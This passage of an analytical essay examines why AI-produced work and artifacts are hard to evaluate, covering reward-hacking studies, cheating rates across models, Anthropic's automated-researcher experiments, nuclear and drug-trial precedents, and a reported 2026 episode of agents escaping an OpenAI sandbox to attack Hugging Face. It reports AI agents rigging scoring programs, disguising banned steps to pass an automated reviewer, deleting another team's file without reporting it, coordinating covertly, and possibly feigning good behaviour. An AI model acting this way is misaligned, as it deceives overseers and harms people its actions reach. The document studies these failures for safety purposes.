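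When an AI is trained on reviewers' approval, the flaws that remain in its work are mostly ones that reviewers miss, so the work can look much better than it is. Suppose a research report would contain 100 flaws without this training, and reviewers would notice 60 of them. Training removes 55 of those 60 and, by luck, 5 of the other 40. The new report is much better, with 40 flaws instead of 100, but reviewers notice only 5 instead of 60, so they may conclude that it is twelve times as good. After they fix the flaws they notice, 35 remain, compared with 40 without the training.

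AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers' knowledge of where students and colleagues usually go wrong may not transfer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test for whether another model is secretly plotting and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is obvious once pointed out, but a reviewer might never think to check the file name. Less obvious clues could also reveal a test, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details a person wouldn't notice.

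Reviewers might not understand other errors even after an explanation, because the argument uses concepts that people don't have. Reviewers who face hundreds of AI-written papers will also spend less time on each.

How common such errors are now is unclear. Many current errors are easy to catch. For example, 29% of GPT-5.5's attempts at impossible coding tasks included a false statement that the task was finished, according to OpenAI figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, and a reviewer could discover this by running the code. Bowkis and colleagues argue from how training works that later errors will be harder to catch than human ones, but nobody has yet measured this.

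Human researchers make errors of judgement too, and science usually recovers. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give it up. Their mistake caused no serious harm in the meantime. A company that wrongly concludes its new AI system is safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

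Bowkis and colleagues examine two ways to make AI reliable at such tasks. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can judge, such as predicting the results of experiments on honesty, and hope that the skill carries over. But to check whether it has, developers would need to judge the AI's work on the original tasks, which they can't do.

The other way is scalable oversight. Dividing a safety assessment into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge, and some may not be. For example, assessors might have to judge how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a large one, and experts disagree about questions like that. Somebody also has to put the parts together. A single fact settled the software debate, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain results that may share the same hidden assumption, and existing methods don't account for this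 well.

These are serious objections to relying on AI-written safety research, but they don't show that AI help is useless. A reviewer who misses half the errors is better than one who misses 80%, provided the company doesn't treat the review as proof. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest experiments that could settle some of these questions. Researchers could give non-experts a task that experts can judge reliably, then measure how much closer each method brings the non-experts' verdicts to the experts'.

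### Where AI help keeps judges ahead

AI help is most likely to keep evaluation ahead of generation when it reduces a hard question to a small one that the judge can settle independently. This is often possible for programs, mathematics and logic puzzles, because an AI critic can point to an input that makes the program fail or a step that doesn't follow. A better critic finds more of these flaws, and each one stays about as easy to confirm. Evaluation could stay ahead for a long time on these tasks, as long as the critic really looks for flaws and the judge checks what it reports.

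No experiment has shown that AI help lets people reliably judge forecasts, strategies or assessments of a new AI's safety that are beyond their own ability. When an AI critic disputes such work, the critic may be right, but the judge often has no independent way to check and ends up choosing the side that sounds better. AI is already more persuasive than the best human debaters, so how convincing each side sounds is a bad basis for high-stakes decisions.

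Many tasks contain both kinds of question. A critic examining the waste company's microbe might notice that one of its enzymes resembles those that destroy penicillin. A laboratory could mix the enzyme with penicillin and measure how much was left the next day, so the company wouldn't have to trust the critic or understand the genome. If the critic found nothing, the company would have no comparable experiment to run. It would have to decide how much the critic's failure to find a problem proves, which depends on how good the critic is and whether it tried to find one.

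## Why meeting a specification does not settle an artifact's other effects

The laboratory can mix the microbe's enzyme with penicillin only if somebody thinks to do so. Every specification has this limit, because people can test an artifact for the effects they wrote down, but it may have others.

A finite list of tests is enough to support the claim that an artifact does what people asked. The waste company, for example, can measure how much PET its microbe breaks down. The claim that the microbe does nothing else that matters is much broader, because it covers every effect that anyone would mind, under every condition in which anyone will use it.

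The conditions alone can combine in too many ways to test. Suppose ten of them might matter, such as temperature, moisture and acidity, and the company wants to try four levels of each. That makes 4^10 combinations, or about a million, which would take two years to test at one minute each. If the company knew that the ten conditions didn't interact, it could vary them one at a time and finish in about 40 tests.

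The effects are even harder to check, because nobody has a list of them. A formal proof can cover every condition and still leave some effects unchecked. For example, a program proven to sort every possible customer list correctly could also send a copy of each list to a competitor, unless the specification rules that out.

### Thompson's circuit

An experiment at the University of Sussex in the 1990s shows how an artifact can pass its test by means nobody had considered. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using a computer to design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

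The chip was a grid of small cells that a user can rewire by changing bits in the chip's memory. Thompson used 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The task would have been trivial with a clock to time the signal, but the circuit had none. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 such cells couldn't do the task.

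The search worked like this:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and measured the output voltage.
3. It scored each circuit, roughly, by the difference between its average output during the 1-kilohertz tones and during the 10-kilohertz tones.
4. It copied the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the better strings. Then it went back to step 2.

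Even this simple score needed a correction. Without it, a quirk in the measuring equipment gave a few points to circuits that just connected the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them.

After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. The run took two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials, while Thompson worked on something else.

Thompson then set cells to a constant value, one after another, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of them. Some of those had no connected path to the output and would have looked useless on a circuit diagram, yet the circuit worked worse without them, in one case much worse. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

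The chip's temperature had been 31 °C, give or take five degrees, during the search, and the finished circuit worked throughout that range. It began to make mistakes when a light bulb next to the chip warmed it to 43 °C, and when the laboratory windows were opened on a cool evening and it cooled to 23.5 °C. When Thompson loaded the same design into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

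The score did not account for temperature or position, so the search did not favour designs that could cope with changes in either. It kept whatever scored well, including designs that depended on the conditions in that laboratory. This happened without any person or AI trying to deceive anyone.

These were mild failures that affected only the circuit's own task, and an electronics engineer would know to test for temperature. But the unconnected cells show that a design can affect its surroundings by a route that isn't in the diagram. If the neighboring cells had been doing other work, the circuit might have disturbed that work without any change in its score.

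### Code that passes its tests

Software is where people now rely most on AI output that has passed a list of tests. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real problems from open-source projects and checks their fixes with the projects' own tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared those test results with the judgement of people who maintain such projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

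The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' general strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had adopted. With the same adjustment, the share of problems that the AI systems solved to the maintainers' satisfaction was 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

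Some of the rejected fixes only had poor style. Others repaired the problem but broke other code. Still others didn't properly repair the problem, even though they passed the tests meant to check that.

METR doesn't conclude that AI systems can't write acceptable code. The systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do considerably better. Still, METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found the same pattern in 18 larger tasks, where AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use without changes.

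Stricter tests are not an easy remedy, because a test can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that is just as good.

### How often AI agents cheat

An AI can also pass a test by avoiding the task, for example by altering the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others from a news report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

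| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models could easily change. But the difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

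In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent did free up the space, so anyone who checked only that would have been satisfied.

In everyday use, people seem to complain about side effects like these more than about rigged tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. It classifies 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI sorted them into categories. Users also notice a missing file sooner than a rigged test, so the true share of reward hacking could be much higher.

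A low cheating rate measured in one test may not hold under other conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that tested agents only one at a time could badly misjudge how a team of them would behave.

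### Why hard optimisation makes a pass less informative

A test that works well on ordinary candidates can mislead when someone searches hard for a candidate that passes it. Suppose each program's score is its true quality plus a test error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the best scorer out of ten programs is 2.2 units above the mean in score and 1.1 in quality, while the best scorer out of a million is 6.9 above in score and 3.4 in quality. The longer search finds a much better program, but its score overstates its quality by about three times as much.

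Quality keeps rising in this example, but it may not when some candidates can pass by a trick. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 passes by a trick, however hard the task is. If one attempt in ten actually solves an easy task, 99.9% of the passes are real solutions. If only one attempt in a million solves a hard task, 99% of the passes are tricks. Passing the same test is therefore much weaker evidence on the hard task, and hard tasks are where people most want AI that is better than they are. If developers then train the model on the passing attempts at the hard task, they mostly teach it the trick.

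Experiments suggest agents cheat more when a task is hard. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 programming tasks, with a note explaining what the files were for, and recorded which agents opened it. Agents opened it more often on the tasks that took models longest to solve. Longer tasks also give an agent more time to come across the folder, but half of the agents that cheated had opened it within the first quarter of the run.

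Optimisation can also damage whatever the score leaves out. If a bus company pays its drivers only for punctuality, some will drive past people waiting at stops because stopping takes time, even if they have nothing against passengers.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In two experiments at Anthropic in 2026, AI agents did alignment research and tried to raise a numerical score for it. In the earlier one, copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The agents' best methods scored far higher than those of the human researchers, but some agents also tried to game the score. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to pick that answer. On a task about judging whether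 programs were correct, another agent ran the programs and read off the results.

Both tricks raised the score without showing how to supervise a stronger model. The researchers noticed them and excluded those entries. They then tried the agents' best method on one of Anthropic's production models, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement. So even with the detected cheating removed, a high score did not ensure the intended result. The method probably depended on the particular models and data the agents had worked with, much as Thompson's circuit depended on one corner of one chip.

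The August experiment had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault.

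Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on measures the agents hadn't worked on. They had hidden one benchmark per fault from the agents, and the top method improved scores on it for all ten faults. They had another AI hold new conversations designed to bring out each fault, and the treated models did better in nearly all of these comparisons. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

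This is good evidence that using several different measures, and holding some back, can keep a score close to what it is meant to measure, but only for faults that researchers already knew how to measure. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on such conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents were optimising their score on those same conversations, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

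As a side effect, all ten August methods lowered the models' scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues had included a check to reject methods that damaged general abilities, but with 200 test questions it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops was small enough to be chance, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand times. This calculation treats the ten results as independent, which is only roughly right because several methods used the same small model.

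The agents still cheated occasionally. Chen and colleagues report that another AI flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark, or disguised a banned step so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of the flagged methods was among the ten that the paper reports. But the researchers say their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might have evaded it.

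### Ways to narrow the gap

A withheld test helps because nobody can optimise against it, but it becomes less reliable as people use it to make decisions. If a developer tries a hundred designs and keeps the one that scores best on the secret test, that design won partly because the test's errors happened to favour it. Chen and colleagues used the secret benchmark to choose between the leading methods, so they relied on the conversations for the final assessment. Designers also can't learn from a test they never see, and a withheld test still only covers effects that somebody thought to measure.

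The tests also have to be out of the AI's reach. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted folder in 34.5% of Roth and colleagues' tasks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the tests to a separate computer environment and had one AI attack them while another repaired the weaknesses. When they then told Claude Opus 5 to cheat, it succeeded in 12.1% of attempts, down from 69.9%, and its success on honest attempts hardly changed. But cheating still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts when the model could read the tests.

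People can also limit where an artifact can act. Thompson's circuit would be reliable inside a box that stays at 31 °C, and an enzyme in a steel tank can't spread through a landfill. The advantage over testing is that limits reduce harm even from effects nobody has thought of. But they can also remove much of the benefit. An agent without permission to delete other teams' files could not have destroyed the file in Gray Swan's scenario, but it also could not have cleared out old files those teams had forgotten. Some effects get through anyway, because a useful artifact has to produce something that people use outside the limits, even if it is only a design that they then build. The limits may also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

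Simpler designs reduce the number of effects that people have to consider. Thompson explains that engineers normally break a circuit into parts they can understand, restrict how those parts affect one another, and then build larger parts from them in the same way. A clock is one such restriction. It makes the circuit wait until its signals have settled, so small differences in speed between cells don't matter. This approach reduces a million combinations of conditions to 40, but it makes designs less efficient. Thompson thinks a human design for the same task would have needed significantly more of the chip, and a phone maker that allowed only familiar spirals would have to give up Chenna's pixelated layouts. Simple parts can still interact unexpectedly, and an adversary can also hide a flaw in a simple design, though a reviewer is more likely to find it.

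Thompson preferred to keep the search unrestricted and widen the test. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This adds known conditions to the specification, but it makes the search harder because fewer designs will pass. Thompson also acknowledged that no set of chips can include every combination of conditions.

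Explicit bans take the least effort, and they work well against harms that people can name. When Roth and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, its cheating rate fell from 34.5% to 15.9%. When they told it not to open files containing solutions or tests, the rate fell to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied much less. Its rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general instruction, and it still cheated in 16.3% of tasks when the instructions named the forbidden folder. GLM-5.2 had already run files from that folder, and wrote in its reasoning that the instruction banned only reading them.

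A ban may also shift models towards other kinds of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks and a list of prohibited behaviours. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but a larger share of the remaining cheating was probing the test equipment instead of searching the web for answers. Bans also make agents less useful, since an agent that must never touch a test file can't repair a broken test.

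Only containment and simpler designs offer much protection against a harm that nobody has imagined; bans and tests do not help. But containing or simplifying an output reduces its value most when that value comes from acting widely or departing from familiar designs.

### Nobody checks every effect of human artifacts either

People have always used things, such as thalidomide and the chlorofluorocarbons in old refrigerators, without knowing all their effects. No AI designed either, and people had good reasons to use both. Refusing every artifact with unchecked effects would have meant refusing vaccines and bread as well.

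This objection is right that a complete check can't be the standard. The relevant comparison is between the unlisted effects of an AI's artifact and those of the human-made artifact people would otherwise use. People usually have some reason to expect the unlisted effects of the human-made one to be tolerable. For example, a new bridge is much like thousands of older bridges, and a technician who has to free up storage knows that colleagues want to keep their work, even if nobody has written a rule about it.

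An AI's artifact can have those advantages too. If an AI designs an ordinary bridge from ordinary parts, engineers can compare it with the same thousands of bridges. Training can teach a model what people would find unacceptable, although it evidently doesn't always, since the cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The objection is largely correct for work of this kind. An AI may even do better than people, because it can run far more tests for side effects than a human designer has time for.

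The comparison is less reassuring when an output is valuable because it departs from what people have built before. Human engineers mostly stay close to designs whose effects they know, partly out of habit and partly because they couldn't analyse anything else. Thompson's search wasn't restricted to familiar designs and tried about 250,000 circuits, so it could find one that used physical effects an engineer would have eliminated. An AI that searches more widely will find more designs like that, some of them much better than any human design, and people will be less able to predict their other effects from experience with older artifacts.

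How much an artifact's unknown dependencies matter depends on what the artifact can affect. Thompson's circuit mistook one tone for another on a cold evening. Chenna's chips may have equally odd dependencies, which a phone maker would discover when a few amplifiers failed. Not knowing the dependencies of a microbe that reproduces in the open would be far more serious, even if the microbe had been tested at least as thoroughly as the chips.

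## When testing an AI-designed artifact is itself dangerous

People usually discover an artifact's odd dependencies by trying it and seeing what goes wrong. That works when a failed trial costs little, as with a chip that fails on the bench. A trial stops being a safe way to learn when the harm it could cause has any of these features:

- It is irreversible, so people learn from the failure but can't undo it.
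- It spreads beyond the test site, so the testers can't stop it by ending the trial.
- It appears only at full scale, so small trials go well and the first informative one is the real thing.
- It appears late, when the artifact is already in wide use.

Testing an AI-designed artifact is dangerous when the harm it might cause is irreversible or can spread. A small, short trial can't reveal harm that appears only late or at full scale, so people have to run a larger or longer one. If that harm is also irreversible or able to spread, a trial large or long enough to reveal it can also cause it.

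All four could apply to the waste company's plastic-eating microbe, which nobody could recall or confine once it was loose in a landfill. Scale matters because a small trial will probably miss a rare event. Suppose the microbe passes a resistance gene to another species once in every 10^14 cell divisions. A trial in sealed vials that covers 10^11 divisions has about a one in a thousand chance of showing a transfer. In a landfill where the microbe divides 10^17 times a day, there would be about a thousand transfers a day. Hospital doctors might be the first to notice, years later, after the company had treated five hundred landfills.

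### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer were studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a hydrogen bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that either bomb would create heat unprecedented on Earth. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, explains that this heat might in theory have started a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea, which would have spread around the world. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

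A smaller explosion would not have been hot enough to settle the question, so the physicists had to rely on calculation. A reaction spreads through air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it, and hot air loses energy quickly as radiation. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculations in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. They concluded that the losses exceed the gains however hot the air gets. Where they didn't know a quantity, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, they assumed a high value so as not to underestimate the danger.

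Some physicists had never been worried. Nautilus reports that Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's original calculations and said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". In public, though, Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" and said it needed to be examined in detail.

The first bomb exploded in July 1945 without igniting the air, so the check seems to have missed nothing that mattered. But it had serious weaknesses. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and that the scientists wanted the bomb to work, which could have biased them. A few people also decided for everyone else that the check was good enough. Even the 1946 report recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

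Assuming the worst about each known reaction protects against getting its strength wrong, but not against leaving an important reaction out of the calculation. A later test failed because the calculation had left one out.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners had expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield was nearly twice the maximum predicted.

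The scientists at Los Alamos calculated that the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel would contribute to the explosion, and assumed that the lithium-7 would not. According to Brookings, lithium-6 made up only 40% of the lithium, so they had treated more than half of it as inert. Ord writes that lithium-7 actually contributed more of the energy than lithium-6. This is the usual explanation, although the National Security Archive noted in 2014 that the US government still kept the exact reasons for the miscalculation secret.

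The planners also misjudged the fallout, even though they had run a similar test. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, explains that a 1952 hydrogen bomb test on a coral reef had produced a lot of contamination, but the wind blew it over open sea. The only radiation monitors seem to have been on the islands, so many planners believed there had been very little fallout. A reef is an especially bad place to test a hydrogen bomb because coral breaks into pieces heavy enough to fall back quickly, while they are still highly radioactive.

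In 1954 the fallout reached inhabited islands more than 100 miles away, and the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. The US Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health, and afterwards replaced it with one ten times as large. One fisherman died that September, possibly in part because of the radiation. Other harm took decades to appear. According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute estimates that up to 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae were caused by fallout from US tests.

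Ord uses Bravo to question the calculation about igniting the air. By 1954 the scientists knew more about fusion and had spent much longer on the problem, yet they still made a major error. Ord therefore doubts that the chance of a major error in 1942 was below 1%. Bravo shows that first-rate physicists with a great deal at stake can leave out a reaction that matters. But one later mistake can't establish a figure like 1%, and predicting a bomb's yield takes more precision than ruling out a runaway reaction.

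The trial's radiological disaster was also avoidable, according to Wellerstein, even with the uncertainty about yield and weather. The largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet one of 50 megatons in 1961, produced much less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground. People who can't predict how large an effect will be can still choose test conditions that reduce the damage if they are wrong.

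### Six volunteers in London

In March 2006, six healthy men in a London clinic received TGN1412, an antibody developed by TeGenero. It activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, and TeGenero hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the company had tested the antibody on human white blood cells and in monkeys, which tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. The volunteers got 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller.

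Within minutes, the six men's immune systems began releasing large amounts of inflammatory chemicals, and all six then suffered life-threatening organ failure. All survived, some with permanent injuries. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, it took six years to work out why the earlier tests had not revealed the danger.

The main explanation is a difference between monkeys and people. The antibody acts on a molecule called CD28, and *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* traces the reaction to a kind of T cell that differs between those monkeys and people in whether it carries CD28. The company had believed only that the monkeys' version of the molecule matched the human one. The safety margin of 500 meant very little because the monkeys couldn't have this reaction at any dose. It would have protected the volunteers if people were merely more sensitive than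 monkeys to the same effect. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the other end of the antibody, which binds to different cells.

Even without understanding any of this, the investigators would probably have injured one man instead of six if they had waited a day after dosing the first. They dosed the men so close together that the first was already ill when the sixth got his infusion. The harm was limited to the men who received the antibody because antibodies don't reproduce.

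Waiting a day doesn't help when harm appears late. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated a hundred times the human dose, and 43 patients had taken the drug for two or four weeks with no initial sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two needed transplants. When researchers later gave fialuridine to infected woodchucks for longer, the animals got sick from the twelfth week onward, so a woodchuck test could have given a warning, but only if it had lasted three months.

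### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

When people can't safely test something, they rely on an argument that it is safe, and the argument may have a flaw. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose it puts that risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

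10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer. Even a report that proved the catastrophe impossible would leave a risk of one in a million.

The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted.

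They also describe a real case. Before a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started up, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

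The collider's safety analysis was flawed because it was based partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the visible stars. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and estimated the risk of such a disaster at below one in a trillion per year.

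So the collider was safe even though the argument was flawed. That is why P(X | not A) matters so much, and it is the hardest term to estimate. If it were one in ten instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would rise to one in 10,000.

It could be higher still if an AI supplies both the design and the argument for its safety. An honest mistake in the argument is usually unrelated to whether the design is dangerous. But if the AI wrote the argument to hide a danger, the argument is flawed because the design is dangerous, so P(X | not A) is close to one. If the chance of a flaw is still one in a thousand, the total risk is also about one in a thousand.

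A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If either one is enough to support the original estimate, the total in the first example falls to about two in a billion. A later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva used this approach, giving three arguments, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. Arguments from two copies of the same AI model don't count as independent.

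Ord and colleagues reject the objection that the formula forbids everything because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of doing this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. A new organism that reproduces could plausibly cause harm. Even so, a one-in-a-million risk is worth taking unless the possible loss is around a million times the benefit.

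### Designed viruses and mirror life

Hie's team could safely build hundreds of AI-designed bacteriophages and keep the ones that worked, because bacteriophages infect only bacteria. The developers of the AI models had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Using the same procedure with a virus that infects people would be reckless, because a successful design would itself be dangerous. This method is safe only if a design that works better than expected is still harmless.

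Scientists have argued against running the test at all in the case of *mirror life*. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape immune defences and natural predators, and could spread unchecked. They recommended that nobody create one unless there is compelling evidence that it would be safe.

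Researchers thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, though AI design tools might shorten that. Any evidence that the bacteria are safe would have to be gathered without creating a living one, so people would have to rely on an argument, as they did before the first atomic bomb test. This time they have much longer to check the argument, and they can do so in public.

### An evaluation that caused the harm

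In July 2026, a test of AI systems directly caused harm. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in an isolated environment. According to The Decoder, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype started to break out of it on 9 July. They then attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI and two outside organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR (2026) and Redwood Research had sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that the agents, which were supposed to be in separate sandboxes, had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. One of the investigators puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).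 The agents had also spent days trying to make the scoring program accept cheats.

The harm spread beyond the test site, and part of it depended on many agents working together. But the damage was limited, and people could investigate it and change their methods afterwards. METR also refers to earlier incidents during training.

This kind of accident is hard to avoid completely because developers have to choose how strongly to contain a model before they know how capable it is. In a test of how well a model can break into computers, one that does much better than expected may also be able to break out of the test. By contrast, testing a bridge doesn't become more dangerous if the bridge is stronger than expected. The safest approach is to build containment for a model far more capable than anyone expects, but that costs more and may make the test less realistic.

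### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's main worry is about a trial that nobody could investigate afterwards. On the MIRI list he describes a *first critical try*, the first time people run an AI so capable that everyone dies if its aims are bad. He accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. But he gives several reasons to doubt that it will be enough:

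- A more capable AI has options that a weaker one lacks, so new problems can appear and old ones can come back after a fix.
- Some problems need a real opportunity. An AI may never have had a realistic chance to overpower its programmers until it is already dangerous.
- An AI might deliberately behave well to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that this problem appears about midway through the order in which such problems emerge, in which case about half of the others would appear only after it.
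- People can't rehearse a pivotal act. Nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning every GPU, because other people would notice.

In his 2022 reply, Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but argues that people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. On this view, staged trials, simulation and containment replace one very large risk with many smaller ones. Researchers can also create a problem on purpose in a weak system, for example by training a small model to deceive them and then testing ways to detect the deception.

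Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if researchers foresee all the really dangerous problems, produce them early, and find solutions that still work later. If there were ten such problems and researchers had a 95% chance of handling each, they would have only about a 60% chance of handling all ten. But this calculation assumes that missing one is fatal. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, a missed problem may first cause a failure that people survive, as in July 2026.

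Testing in stages helps only if the early stages can reveal the flaw. Suppose a new artifact goes through five trials of increasing size, all below full scale, and each independently has an even chance of revealing a given flaw. Together they catch it about 97% of the time. If one flaw in five appears only at full scale, the five trials catch about 78% of flaws, and adding more small trials cannot raise that above 80%.

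Simulation has a similar limit. Chenna's program could simulate radio chips because engineers know the equations for how metal and electric fields behave. Los Alamos also calculated its prediction for Bravo from known physics, but left out what lithium-7 would do. People can simulate a million designs without risk, but anything the model leaves out will be missing from every trial.

### When small trials carry over

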